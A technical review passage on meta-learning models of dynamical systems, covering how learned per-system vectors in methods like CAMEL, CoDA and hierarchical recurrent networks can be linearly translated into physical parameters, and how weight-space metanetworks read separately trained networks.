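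Making the vectors longer than necessary does little harm to prediction, but it makes the translator harder to fit. *Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems* used vectors of length 1,024 to predict a predator–prey model in which two quantities varied, but vectors of length 2 to recover those quantities.

### A worked translation

Say that three labelled systems have the learned vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and that their true variables are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4). The first system gives the first column of $P$ and the second system gives the second:

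$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third system serves as a check, and $P$ does turn (1, 1) into (3, 4). For a new system with $w = (0.5, 2)$, the translator returns

$$\varphi = (2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 2,\ \ 1 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 2) = (3,\ 6.5)$$

Now suppose the measurements of the first variable are slightly off, at 2.3, 0.7 and 3.3 instead of 2, 1 and 3. Fitting only the first two systems makes the top row of $P$ (2.3, 0.7), and the estimate for the new system drops from 3 to 2.55. Least squares on all three systems gives a top row of (2.4, 0.8) and an estimate of 2.8.

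More generally, if the label errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the estimate for a new vector $w$ has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{w^\top (W^\top W)^{-1} w}$$

where the rows of $W$ are the labelled vectors. With σ = 0.3 and $w = (0.5, 2)$, this is 0.62 for two labelled systems, 0.44 for three, and 0.14 for thirty (ten at each of the three vectors). For $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, which lies among the labelled vectors, three systems already bring it down to 0.12.

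How much the labelled vectors differ matters more than how many there are. Suppose the two labelled vectors are nearly the same, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), with true values of 2 and 2.1 for the first variable. If the measurements are again off by 0.3 in opposite directions, at 2.3 and 1.8, the top row of $P$ becomes (2.3, −5), and the estimate for (0.5, 2) is −8.85 instead of 3.

More labels don't reduce errors in $w$ itself. If noise in the new system's recordings shifts both entries of $w$ by 0.1, the estimates shift by 0.3 and 0.4 even with the correct $P$.

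### Three charges

In the first experiment, Blanke and Lelarge simulated three point charges at fixed places in a plane. They varied the charges between 1 and 5, computed the potential on a 20 × 20 grid and trained a network with four hidden layers of 16 units and $r = 3$. For each test system, they estimated $w$ from a few points and translated it into charges. With 10 training systems, the average relative error over 30 test systems with random charges was below 1%.

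That is a good result from ten labelled systems, though the setting is close to ideal because the potential is exactly linear in the charges and all the systems share one grid. The amount of noise is also unclear. The paper reports adding noise of size 0.1 to the test values. With ten such points and three unknowns, least squares can't normally get the mean squared prediction error below about 0.003, but the reported error was 0.0001. Perhaps the noise was in different units.

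### Robots whose mass changes

The cartpole is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. The simulated training set had four versions, with a cart mass of 1 or 2 and a pole mass of 0.2 or 0.5, and eight trajectories of 200 points for each version. The test masses came from a wider range, roughly 1 to 3 for the cart. After adapting on 50 samples from a new cartpole, the model computed the forces needed to swing the pole up along a set path. Only CAMEL followed the path well. The textbook equation did worse because it leaves out friction and so underestimates the force.

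In a second run, the cart's mass doubled partway through. The cart left its path at first, then CAMEL updated $w$, brought the cart back to the path and identified the new mass. Four training systems can't test a translator with $r = 4$, so the evidence that the translation worked on the cartpole comes from this run. The paper describes the outcome but doesn't give an error for the mass.

The published update rule weights all measurements equally. If a mass changes from 1 to 2 after 100 steps and the motion stays similar, the estimate after another 100 steps would be about 1.5. Discounting old measurements or restarting the estimate would help the rule track sudden changes.

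For Upkie, the wheeled robot, the training data were balancing runs with ten torso masses between 0.5 and 10 kg. Its controller runs 200 times a second, which leaves 5 milliseconds for each update. CAMEL updated within that time and tracked the change when the torso's mass quadrupled, while two other methods that adapt by gradient descent were too slow. CAMEL's predictions couldn't be used directly to control the robot, so they were compared with the torques that the existing controller applied.

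### A capacitor that is only locally linear

In the last experiment, the system is not linear in its true variables. The two electrodes of a capacitor are slightly misaligned, and the true variables are the angle and displacement of the upper one. No formula gives the field, and the misalignment doesn't enter it as a coefficient. But any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, so for small misalignments the field is close to a fixed part plus a part proportional to the misalignment. The translator here includes an intercept.

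Blanke and Lelarge trained on ten capacitors, tested on five, and repeated the experiment with all misalignments multiplied by a factor ε between 0 and 1. The translator identified the misalignment well for small ε, and the error grew as ε increased. This is expected because the linear part of the effect is proportional to ε and the largest neglected part to ε², so the relative error should grow roughly in proportion to ε until higher-order terms matter. The mean squared error of the predicted field was 0.00019 at ε = 0.1 and 0.026 at ε = 1.

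### The same regression on other methods

For comparison, Blanke and Lelarge trained the same underlying network with several other methods and fitted the same linear translator to each method's system-specific weights. How well the translator can work depends on what those weights are.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) adapts every parameter in the network by gradient descent. For the charges that is about 900 numbers per system, and ten labelled systems come nowhere near fixing 900 coefficients. CoDA gives each system a short vector, but the vector changes weights throughout the network, so its effect on the output is generally non-linear and no single matrix need exist. (It has its own way of estimating parameters, which a later section covers.)

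ANIL adapts only the last layer, so its predictions are linear in $w$, as in CAMEL, and the algebra behind Proposition 1 would apply if the training error reached zero. But when the cart's mass doubled, the translator recovered the new mass from CAMEL's weights and not from ANIL's. The likely reason is that ANIL reached $w$ by taking one gradient step from a common starting point in training but at least ten at test time, so the training and test vectors may not be comparable.

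The authors also compared mean squared prediction errors, including those of R2-D2, which fits the last layer with a formula similar to least squares:

| Method | Charges | Cartpole | Upkie | Capacitor, ε = 0.1 | Capacitor, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.16 | 1.8 | 0.015 | – | – |
| ANIL | 0.00092 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.0011 | 0.036 |
| CoDA | 0.082 | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.0010 | 0.026 |
| R2-D2 | 0.00012 | 0.0085 | 0.023 | 0.00042 | 0.00031 |
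| CAMEL | 0.00010 | 0.0031 | 0.0082 | 0.00019 | 0.026 |

On the charges, R2-D2 nearly matches CAMEL, which suggests that much of the advantage there comes from the linear form and from solving for $w$ exactly. In the last column, R2-D2's error at full misalignment is about 80 times lower than CAMEL's, and lower than its own error at ε = 0.1, although the paper describes the methods as performing similarly in this case. The figure may be a misprint. If it isn't, CAMEL is far from the best choice for large misalignments.

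CAMEL was also the fastest to train per gradient step. MAML took 30 times as long, R2-D2 20 times, ANIL 10 times and CoDA twice as long.

### Running the translation backwards

If $r = n$, the matrix $P$ has an inverse, and one can go from true variables to network parameters. In the worked example,

$$P^{-1} = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

so a system with true variables (5, 5) needs $w = (2, 1)$. Putting that vector into the network predicts how the system behaves before anyone has recorded it. In practice a second regression, from φ to $w$, estimates the inverse map directly. An engineer who knows the weight of a load could use it to prepare a robot's controller before the robot picks the load up.

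Predicting without data reduces accuracy for some systems but not others. For the slightly misaligned capacitor (ε = 0.1), the error was 0.00019 both without data and with 30 measured points. For the three charges, the error was 0.003 without data and 0.0001 with ten measured points. For the fully misaligned capacitor, it was 0.065 without data and 0.026 with measured points.

Blanke and Lelarge also trained on four positive charges and then predicted the field with two of them negative, an arrangement related to a type of ion trap. Their plots show good predictions both with five measured points and with none, while the other methods failed. These charges were far outside the training range, so success depended on the potential being linear in them, which the training data alone couldn't have established.

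### Is such a map out of reach for other networks?

For black-box architectures, Blanke and Lelarge write that working out the symmetries and computing a map to the true variables "seems out of reach", because there are often very few training systems. The worry is reasonable because, as Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, one can always transform a model's hidden variables non-linearly without changing their distribution, and a flexible network can learn to undo the transformation. The model then fits equally well, but its hidden variables mean something different.

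But the remark is too strong as a general statement. In the same year, Li and colleagues built such a map for a network that takes the system-specific vector as an ordinary input alongside the state, so the vector can have any non-linear effect. They used labelled training systems to fit a smooth invertible map from the vectors to the true variables. They then used this map to estimate the variables of 100 unseen systems for each of three oscillators, one of them a pendulum, in about two seconds per system.

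*Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems* provides another counterexample. It also feeds the vector in as an input, but its training rewards networks whose output is close to linear in the vector. A linear translator fitted on only nine predator–prey systems recovered two growth and interaction rates for four new ones, even with moderate noise in the recordings. With more noise, it became noticeably less accurate for systems outside the range of the nine. The same regression on CoDA's vectors had a mean squared error of 0.0157, or a typical error of about 0.13, even without noise. Both rates enter the predator–prey equations linearly, so this extends CAMEL's result to a more flexible network but does not test it on harder physics.

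The strongest theoretical answer comes from Ye and colleagues in the Meta-iLaD paper. They prove that a general non-linear model can recover the variables that distinguish its environments up to order, scale and shift, which is a smaller ambiguity than CAMEL's. The model has to infer the variables from other recordings of the same environment, and with $d$ variables it needs at least $2d + 1$ sufficiently different sets of such recordings. The proof also assumes that the variables follow independent normal distributions given those recordings, and that different values always produce different data. In simulations, the correlation between recovered and true variables was 0.98 for a pendulum and 0.99 for a cartpole. (An encoder computes these values from the recordings, so they are activations and not learned parameters in the strict sense.)

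Black-box networks can be translated, but not automatically. In the Meta-iLaD comparison, a model that inferred its variables from the same recording it had to reproduce reached correlations of only 0.24 and 0.06. CAMEL still has the advantage that the form of the map is known in advance, so it needs few labels.

Most of the recent work with the same linear form leaves out the translator, though the plasma study by Chemlal and colleagues is an exception. *Function Encoders* (2025) also combines learned functions with coefficients from least squares, but recomputes the coefficients during training instead of storing them. *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025) uses such a model for a robot that crosses different terrains, and updates the coefficients as the robot drives. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review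 of models that run alongside real machines, notes that coefficients of this kind need not have a direct physical meaning. Anyone who has such a model could add a translator later by measuring the true variables of about a dozen of the systems it already covers.

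## Translating when the true variables act non-linearly

CAMEL multiplies fixed features by the entries of $w$, so it suits variables that are coefficients in the system's equation. Many variables aren't. In a standard model of how yeast breaks down sugar, one reaction runs at the rate

$$\frac{k_1 S_1 S_6}{1 + (S_6/K_1)^4}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_6$ are the concentrations of two chemicals. Doubling $k_1$ doubles the rate everywhere, so one feature with an adjustable coefficient can represent it. But raising $K_1$ from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the rate by 1.9 when $S_6$ is 0.5 and by 8.5 when $S_6$ is 1. The curve changes shape, and rescaling a single feature can't reproduce that.

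Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, measured how much this matters. They trained one network on nine yeast systems with different values of $k_1$ and $K_1$, adjusting only the last layer for each system, which gives predictions of the same form as CAMEL's. The error was about 12 times as high as when they adjusted weights throughout the network. For a predator–prey model, in which the varying quantities are coefficients, adjusting only the last layer worked slightly better.

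When the true variables act non-linearly, the system-specific vector has to affect more of the network. The output then also depends non-linearly on the vector, and Proposition 1 no longer guarantees that a matrix can translate the vector into the true variables. A matrix still works in most of the published experiments.

### CoDA

The method that Kirchmeyer and colleagues developed is CoDA, one of the rivals in the comparison with CAMEL. It computes all the weights θ of a system's network from a short vector $w$:

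$$\theta = \theta_0 + D w$$

The list $\theta_0$ and the matrix $D$ are the same for every system. Each column of $D$ is a direction in which the weights can move, and the entries of $w$ set how far they move in each direction. In these experiments, $w$ had at most two entries. The network returns the rate of change of the system's state, and a numerical solver turns this into a trajectory.

Training adjusts $\theta_0$, $D$ and all the vectors $w$ together. A penalty on large entries in $D$ and $w$ keeps the networks of all systems close to $\theta_0$. For a new system, the program freezes $\theta_0$ and $D$ and fits $w$ to a single trajectory by gradient descent. For the predator–prey model, this trajectory is only about 20 points long.

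When the team plotted the learned vectors for the predator–prey systems next to the true variables, one set looked like a linear transformation of the other. They worked out the transformation from the training systems and applied it to new ones:

| System | Varying quantities | Labelled systems | Mean error inside the training range | Mean error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 2 | 9 | 0.15% | 0.73% |
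| Reacting chemicals that diffuse | 2 | 4 | 0.37% | 0.74% |
| Fluid flow | 1 | 5 | 0.10% | 0.51% |

These are very good estimates from four to nine labelled systems. For each of the first two rows, the test covered 2,601 new systems, about three quarters of them outside the training range. However, there is no mention of measurement noise in the description of the simulations. The results also omit the yeast model, the only one of the four benchmarks with a variable that isn't a coefficient.

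### A recurrent network for chaotic systems

Brenner and colleagues wanted networks that also reproduce the long-run behaviour of chaotic systems, in which two nearly identical starting points soon lead to completely different trajectories. Their main example is the Lorenz-63 system:

$$\dot x = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \dot y = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \dot z = xy - \beta z$$

The constants σ, ρ and β are its control parameters, which means that they decide what kind of motion the system settles into. With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3 the motion is chaotic, while some other values lead to a repeating cycle. A second example is the Rössler system:

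$$\dot x = -y - z, \qquad \dot y = x + ay, \qquad \dot z = b + z(x - c)$$

It changes from a cycle to chaos as $c$ rises from 3.8 to 4.8. For both systems, the control parameters are the true variables φ that a translator should recover.

The model works like this:

1. Each system has its own feature vector $w$, which starts out random.
2. Shared matrices turn $w$ into the weights of that system's network. Each weight is a weighted sum of the entries of $w$. For Lorenz-63, six features determine 1,056 weights.
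3. The network computes the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + W_1 \max(0,\ W_2 s_t + h_2) + h_1$$

4. It then takes its own output as the next input, and so on along the recording. A network with such a loop is called recurrent.
5. During training, the program moves each computed state a little way towards the recorded one before the next step, 20% of the way at first and 2% by the end. In a chaotic system, small errors would otherwise grow until gradient descent became useless.
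6. Gradient descent changes the feature vectors and the shared matrices together, with steps ten times larger for the features.

After training, the network generates a trajectory from a starting state alone. Because a chaotic trajectory can't be matched point by point for long, the team compared how often the true and simulated trajectories visit each region, using a measure that is 0 for a perfect match. Over 64 Lorenz systems, each with a noisy recording of 1,000 time steps, the median was 0.39 for this hierarchical model and 1.4 for CoDA. When the team trained a separate network of the same design for each system, those networks scored 1.82.

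A more flexible link between features and weights didn't help. When the team replaced the weighted sums in step 2 with a small neural network, the median rose from 0.39 to 0.85. The design of the recurrent network also matters. A plain recurrent network also benefited from sharing, but an LSTM, a more complex type with internal memory, reached only 2.3.

### What the features track

In the simplest test, ten Lorenz systems differed only in ρ, from 28 to 80, and each had a single feature. After training, the feature was a linear function of ρ, although the program had never received ρ. The same was true of $c$ in ten Rössler systems. The result also held when the team used a quite different network, a Markov neural operator, in the same scheme, with a linear fit to its features accounting for 97% of the variation in ρ.

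Next, they gave each of the ten Lorenz systems ten features, far more than necessary. The direction of greatest variance still explained over 85% of the variation, and the first three directions explained almost all of it. Positions along the second and third directions followed ρ² and ρ³. The learned vectors therefore lie along a curve, but a linear translator can still recover ρ because it needs only one direction in which position is proportional to ρ.

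The learned features separate the control parameters less cleanly when all three vary. The 64 systems covered every combination of four values each of ρ, σ and β. Three features per system were enough for good imitation, but six worked best. In the six-feature model, the first direction of variance followed ρ and the second followed β, while σ appeared as small steps within the larger steps for β.

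This nesting shows that the features contain σ, but not that a translator could recover it in general. Suppose the position along the second direction were $10\beta + \sigma$, with σ between 8 and 11. If β must be a whole number, a position of 29 means β = 2 and σ = 9. If β can take any value, 29 could also mean β = 1.9 and σ = 10, and the translator would need another direction along which β and σ affect the position differently. Brenner and colleagues show the arrangement in plots and don't give a regression score for σ.

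The eight systems with periodic motion, out of 64, fell outside the regular grid that the others formed. They also differed from the rest along the third and fourth directions. A linear translator fitted only on chaotic systems could therefore be badly wrong for periodic ones, even at values of ρ, σ and β close to those it was fitted on.

### Twelve numbers for an artery

The largest test used simulated blood flow in 4,374 healthy adults aged 25 to 75. For each person, a detailed physical model produced 52 waveforms: pressure, flow velocity, artery cross-section and an optical pulse signal at 13 places in the body. The hierarchical model learned 12 features per person from the waveforms, which it reproduced almost perfectly. Brenner and colleagues then fitted a translator from the features to 32 blood-flow variables, such as heart rate, artery diameters and blood pressure. Linear regression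 gave a mean R² of 0.83, and random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curves, gave 0.87.

Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions testing on held-out people for these scores. This hardly matters for the linear translator, because with 13 coefficients per variable and 4,374 people, scoring the regression on the people it was fitted to raises R² by only about 0.001. It could be a serious problem for the random forest's score, because random forests can fit their own training data far too well. A forest of full-depth trees would normally score well above 0.87 on its own training data here, which suggests that the team held people back or restricted the trees, though they report neither. We also don't know how well the translator would do for a new person whose features are estimated after training.

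Twelve features can predict so many variables partly because the variables overlap. Pulse pressure is systolic minus diastolic pressure, for example, and cardiac output is heart rate times the volume pumped per beat. (The appendix names only 28 of the 32, and the regression leaves out one of these because it was almost the same for everyone.)

A more important qualification is that the team standardized every waveform separately for each person, which removes its average level and amplitude. The pressure waveform therefore no longer contains the person's mean blood pressure. The translator can estimate mean pressure only as far as it correlates with the shape and timing of the waves in this simulated population, and that correlation might be different in real patients. Both variables that the team singles out for an R² above 0.97 (how long the heart ejects blood in each beat and how fast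 the pulse wave travels) concern timing, which standardization preserves.

### What sharing changes

In the same study, the team also trained a separate network for each of the ten Lorenz systems, without shared matrices, and looked for the directions of greatest variance in the raw weights. The variation was spread over many directions, and none stood out as one did for the learned features.

The shorter length of the feature vectors, compared with the full list of weights, doesn't explain the contrast. Ten systems can differ in at most nine independent directions, and ten features per system are enough to represent all nine. Training with shared matrices still put most of the variation into one direction.

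The likely reason is that the shared matrices give each entry of $w$ the same role in every system. Two Lorenz systems with ρ = 50 and ρ = 51 need almost the same network, and when they share the matrices, almost the same features will produce it. Separately trained networks differ in the order and scale of their hidden units, and these differences can easily be larger than those caused by ρ. The comparison shows only that the main directions of variance in the separate networks' raw weights don't reveal ρ. The networks may still contain information about it.

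Sharing also makes better use of short recordings, and its advantage over separate networks was largest with 500 time steps or fewer. Adding systems improved the results substantially until there were about 16. When the total amount of data was held constant, networks trained on more systems reached a set level of accuracy sooner.

### New systems, short recordings and repeated runs

Brenner and colleagues also tested the translation on new systems. They trained the model on nine Lorenz systems with ρ between 28 and 80, then simulated new ones and recorded only 100 time steps of each (one unit of time in the equations). They froze the shared matrices, fitted a single feature to each recording, and converted it to ρ by linear regression. The estimates for 25 new values of ρ within the training range were close to the true ones, and the method also worked for several values outside it. Longer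 recordings gave more precise estimates.

Fitting the feature took six seconds on a laptop, or one second with a faster optimization method. The fit was easy because the error, plotted against the feature, often had just one minimum, near the correct value. These results are stronger evidence for translation than the pulse-wave scores, since neither the network nor the regression was trained on these systems. But only one variable changed, and the results are plotted without an overall error.

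In another experiment, ρ rose linearly from 28 to 68 during a single recording, and the team let the features change with time. The recovered values matched the true ones with an R² of about 0.995. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network received the time as an input and any feature that changed linearly with time would have scored well.

The team also repeated the training up to 20 times from different random starts to see whether the features agreed. Within each run they measured the similarity of every pair of systems by the angle between their feature vectors, then correlated these similarities between runs. The average correlation over five datasets was 0.84, ranging from 0.75 for a ten-variable Lorenz system to 0.90 for Lorenz-63.

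This correlation measures whether the same systems end up close together. The features can still have different values in each run, so a translator fitted on one run can't be used on another. The correlation may also understate the agreement that matters for translation, because stretching one axis of the feature space changes the angles between vectors, but a refitted linear translator would undo the stretch completely.

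Two of the five datasets were brain recordings with no known true variables. One contained 80 one-second recordings of electrical brain activity, half of them epileptic. When the team sorted the feature vectors into two clusters without using the labels, the clusters matched the labels with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the best of five other ways of extracting features. The other dataset, brain scans of ten people, had no labels to check against. Such results show that features can separate groups of patients, but not what the features mean physically.

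### From prediction to control

Much of the work that followed CoDA aims to improve predictions for new systems. *GEPS* (2024) adapts networks that solve partial differential equations. Like CoDA, it uses a compact vector for each system and restricts how the weights can change. *Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems* drops CoDA's matrix $D$, which needs a row for every weight and so is hard to scale to large networks. During training, it predicts each system's motion by starting from another system's vector and extrapolating with a first- or second-order Taylor formula. The formula is accurate only between nearby vectors, so training keeps the vectors close together.

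*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* relies instead on each variable directly affecting only a few parts of the system. In the Lorenz equations, for example, σ appears only in the equation for $x$, ρ only in the one for $y$ and β only in the one for $z$. This property could help separate variables that are nested, as σ and β were above.

In *Learning Transferable Policies from Action-free Time Series Through Dynamical Embeddings* (October 2026), Emonds and Koppe used the feature vectors for control. They trained a hierarchical model, with four features per system, on recordings of 64 Lorenz systems made without any interventions. They then froze the features and used them, with another set of shared matrices, to generate the weights of a controller for each system. Each controller had to hold its system near a target state by nudging two of the three variables. The controllers were trained only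 on the learned models.

The maximum reward was zero, and the reward fell with distance from the target. On the learned models, controllers trained separately for each system averaged −0.023, better than the shared controller's −0.047. The shared controller did better on the true equations, with −0.040 against −0.171. Emonds and Koppe conclude that separate controllers exploit the errors of their own model, and that sharing a controller across systems makes this harder.

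They then simulated 64 new Lorenz systems and fitted only a feature vector to each, without training the controller further. The reward was −0.036, compared with −0.046 when the controller used the vector of a neighbouring training system. The new vectors therefore carried useful information about the new systems, but a neighbour's vector worked nearly as well, so successful control is not a precise test of the features.

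Their most relevant result here comes from 16 double pendulums with different masses and arm lengths. In plots, the feature vectors are arranged by mass ratio and length ratio, even though the equations of motion depend on these ratios non-linearly. The authors didn't fit a translator, so there is no R² to compare with the linear cases. The shared controller balanced the true pendulum upright in 49% of trials. For new double pendulums, fitting a new vector was not significantly better than using a neighbour's.

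### Why is the relation so often linear?

Brenner and colleagues call the interpretability of their features surprising and say its mathematical basis is unclear. They suspect that the features come to encode the control parameters during training because these best distinguish one kind of motion from another. That could explain why the features vary with ρ, but not why they vary linearly.

Kirchmeyer and colleagues give a partial explanation for CoDA. Suppose the system and the network are both linear, and the network exactly reproduces a few labelled systems when $w$ equals their true variables. If every other system is a weighted sum of these few, $w$ equals the true variables for all of them. A second proposition extends this to non-linear networks as long as $w$ is small, because small changes in the weights have a nearly proportional effect on the output. The restriction to small $w$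 also explains why the errors in the table are higher outside the training range.

The argument assumes the translation is correct for the labelled systems and proves that it is then correct for the rest. It also treats a nearly linear effect as exactly linear, so the "perfect" identification in the second proposition is only approximate. Both propositions also require the true variables to be coefficients. Ye and colleagues list CoDA among the methods that don't establish identifiability, which is fair for variables that aren't coefficients, like $K_1$ in the yeast model.

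Even in the chaotic benchmarks, the network learns the change over one short time step, which is almost exactly linear in the true variables. These variables are coefficients in the equations: ρ, σ and β in the Lorenz system, and $c$ in the Rössler system. The long-run motion depends on them in a more complicated way.

In the case of a single feature, a rough calculation suggests why the feature should be linear too. Every weight is then proportional to $w$, and for positive $w$ the network's step becomes

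$$s_{t+1} = w\,a(s_t) + w^2\, b(s_t)$$

with two functions $a$ and $b$ that all systems share. The recordings are only 0.01 time units apart, so in every system the next state is almost the same as the current one, and the two terms together must carry over nearly 100% of it. The share they carry over has the form $\alpha w + \beta' w^2$, which can stay near 1 only in a narrow range. At best it peaks at 1 for some value $w_0$ and has fallen to 0.99 when $w$ is 10% away. An error of 1% per step is already as large as the entire effect of the $-y$ term in the Lorenz equations. The features of all the systems therefore probably lie within about 10% of $w_0$. Over that range $w^2$ changes by up to about 20% in either direction, and all but one percentage point of this is proportional to the change in $w$.

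This doesn't account for $b$ behaving differently in different regions of the state space, and nobody seems to have checked it on trained networks. It also doesn't extend to the 12 features of the pulse-wave model, where the true variables include artery diameters and wave speeds that affect the waveforms through a large physical simulation. For that case there is only the empirical result that a linear translator does well and a random forest does slightly better.

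Emonds and Koppe warn that linear maps from features to weights may be too restrictive when systems differ non-linearly. The yeast model would be a good test, because $k_1$ is a coefficient and $K_1$ is not. CoDA has already imitated nine such systems successfully, and fitting a translator to their vectors would show whether $K_1$ is as easy to recover as $k_1$.

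## Translating the weights of separately trained networks

When the networks share no parameters, a translator has to work from all the weights and biases of each one. It has to learn from many networks which differences between them come from the systems they imitate and which come from random initialization.

The first studies of this kind predicted properties of the networks themselves rather than physical variables. In *Classifying the Classifier*, Eilertsen and colleagues (2020) used a network's weights to predict the settings it was trained with, which are a trace of training in the sense used earlier. In the same year, Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of image classifiers from their weights. Both teams fed ordinary networks either the full list of weights or summary statistics, such as the mean and spread of each layer's weights.

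### The sine-wave experiment

In 2023, Navon and colleagues compared several kinds of input on waves of the form $a\sin(bx)$. They drew $a$ and $b$ uniformly between 0 and 10 and trained 5,000 INRs, one per wave, on the interval from −π to π. Each INR had two hidden layers of 32 units and 1,153 parameters in total. They used 4,000 INRs for training and the rest for validation and testing.

The program made altered copies of each INR by adding noise to its weights and masking some of them at random. It then trained a network to turn each copy into 16 numbers that would be similar only for copies of the same INR. This main training did not use the amplitudes or frequencies. Afterwards, a linear regression predicted $a$ and $b$ from the 16 numbers.

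A variable spread evenly between 0 and 10 has a variance of 100/12, or 8.33. If the reported errors are averages over $a$ and $b$, dividing them by 8.33 and subtracting the result from 1 gives R². The last column comes from a similar comparison, in which the INRs reproduced handwritten digits and the task was to name the digit. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Input or design | Mean squared error, waves | R², waves | Digits named correctly |
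|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, plain network | 7.39 | 0.11 | 18% |
| Raw weights with random reordering | 5.65 | 0.32 | 29% |
| Transformer over rows of weights | 5.11 | 0.39 | 27% |
| Weights aligned to a reference | 4.47 | 0.46 | 59% |
| INR2Vec | 3.86 | 0.54 | 24% |
| DWSNets | 1.39 | 0.83 | 86% |

The plain network given raw weights does hardly better than guessing the mean. The hidden units of one INR can be ordered in (32!)², or about 7 × 10⁷⁰, ways, and the training set contains only one ordering of each INR.

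To add more variety to the training data, the program randomly reorders an INR's hidden units each time the INR comes up in training, in a way that leaves the wave unchanged. This helps, but 500 passes through 4,000 INRs supply only a few million orderings, and the network has to learn from these that order never matters.

Alignment instead puts all the INRs into one order before training, by rearranging the units of each until its weights match a reference network's as closely as possible. For the trolley networks, it would undo the swap but not the scaling. It is also slow. Navon and colleagues used an existing algorithm that aligns many networks in rounds, and on the digits it hadn't finished one round after 24 hours. They settled for a rougher alignment of 1,000 networks and used the average of those as the reference for all the others. Even perfect alignment can't match the weights of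 two networks that build the same wave out of different features.

INR2Vec treats the rows of all the weight matrices as one unordered set. That ignores too much, because moving a row from one layer to another changes the function. It still came second on the waves but did badly on the digits.

### Layers that respect the order of the units

The best design in the table, DWSNets (deep weight-space networks), has the permutation symmetry built in. One of its layers takes in all the weights and biases of an INR and returns a new number for each. Reordering the INR's hidden units must reorder the new numbers to match, without changing their values.

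This requirement leaves few possible formulas. For the biases $b$ of one hidden layer, the only linear one is

$$b_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\, b_i + \beta \sum_j b_j$$

With α = 2 and β = 3, the biases (1, 4) become (17, 23), and the biases (4, 1) become (23, 17). For the weights between two hidden layers, the rows and columns can change order independently, and the formula has four coefficients:

$$W_{ij}^{\text{new}} = \alpha W_{ij} + \beta \sum_k W_{kj} + \gamma \sum_k W_{ik} + \delta \sum_{k,l} W_{kl}$$

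Each new number also depends on the rest of the INR. The biases of a different hidden layer contribute only through their sum, because no unit in one layer corresponds to a particular unit in another. A neighbouring weight matrix shares one set of units with $W$, so the formula keeps those units separate and sums over the others.

For the sine-wave INRs, all these formulas together have 55 coefficients, apart from constant terms. An unrestricted linear layer would have 1,153², or about 1.3 million. A DWSNet stacks several such layers, each with several channels, and applies ReLU between them. A last layer pools over the units, which leaves numbers that don't depend on the order. (In the experiments, Navon and colleagues used maxima in place of the sums.)

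In principle, the restriction does little to limit what a DWSNet can compute. Navon and colleagues prove that a DWSNet can approximate the INR's output on any input and, under mild conditions, any sufficiently smooth property of the function the INR computes. In the second proof, the DWSNet computes the INR's outputs on a fine grid of inputs, and an ordinary network turns those outputs into the answer. This matches the earlier working rule, with the DWSNet computing $f_\theta$ and the ordinary network applying $h$. But the proofs show only that suitable coefficients exist, and training may not find them.

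One remaining problem was that the INRs used sine activations, which have the same sign-flip symmetry as tanh, and DWSNets don't have this symmetry built in. Results also depended heavily on the number of networks. DWSNets correctly identified 67% of the items in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with one INR per picture, and 75% with ten INRs per picture, trained from different starts. The digit experiment used 55,000 training INRs, whereas Blanke and Lelarge recovered three charges from ten systems.

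The team called the results on INRs of CIFAR-10 images unsatisfactory. They suspect that the weights also encode how the INR behaves outside the image, where training never constrained it, and that DWSNets pick up this irrelevant behaviour.

### Networks as graphs

A DWSNet layer has separate coefficients for every pair of weight matrices, so each network shape needs its own design. Graph metanetworks are more flexible. They treat a network as a graph with a node for every unit and an edge for every weight, and each node starts with a short list of numbers computed from its bias. Then the following steps repeat for a few rounds:

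1. For every edge, a small network computes a message from the weight and from the list at the other end.
2. Each node adds up the messages that arrive.
3. Another small network updates the node's list, using that sum.

Finally, the metanetwork adds up the values from all the nodes and converts the total into an estimate. The order of the units doesn't affect any of these sums. Because all nodes use the same small networks, a graph metanetwork also accepts inputs of any size.

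It may still give poor estimates for sizes it wasn't trained on. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to train on narrow networks and apply the result to much wider ones. The paper starts from the fact that networks of different widths can compute the same function. In the trolley network, you can replace each hidden unit with two copies and halve the outgoing weights, so that 5 and 2 become 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1. The push on the trolley stays the same, but sums of messages generally change.

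Three changes to the metanetwork fix this. It multiplies each weight by the number of units in the layer the weight comes from, averages messages instead of summing them, and averages over each hidden layer at the end. The trolley's outgoing weights then enter as 10 and 4 for both networks (2 × 5 and 2 × 2 in the narrow one, 4 × 2.5 and 4 × 1 in the wide one).

The two copies of a unit could also split the 5 unevenly, as 4 and 1. To cover such cases, Ma and colleagues use a matrix-product metanetwork, which restricts the messages further. A weight can only multiply the list at the other end of its edge, much as it multiplies an activation in the original network. This restriction also prevents small weight changes that barely alter the function from changing the estimate much.

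The other difficulty comes from how people usually train wide networks. By default, the output weights of a network with $n$ units in its last hidden layer start at a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying these weights by $n$ gives values that grow as $\sqrt{n}$, so the values start about 6.5 times as large in a network 42 times as wide. The maximal-update parameterization, or μP, instead starts the weights at a typical size of $1/n$, which removes the growth. It also adjusts the learning rates so that networks of different widths train in nearly the same way.

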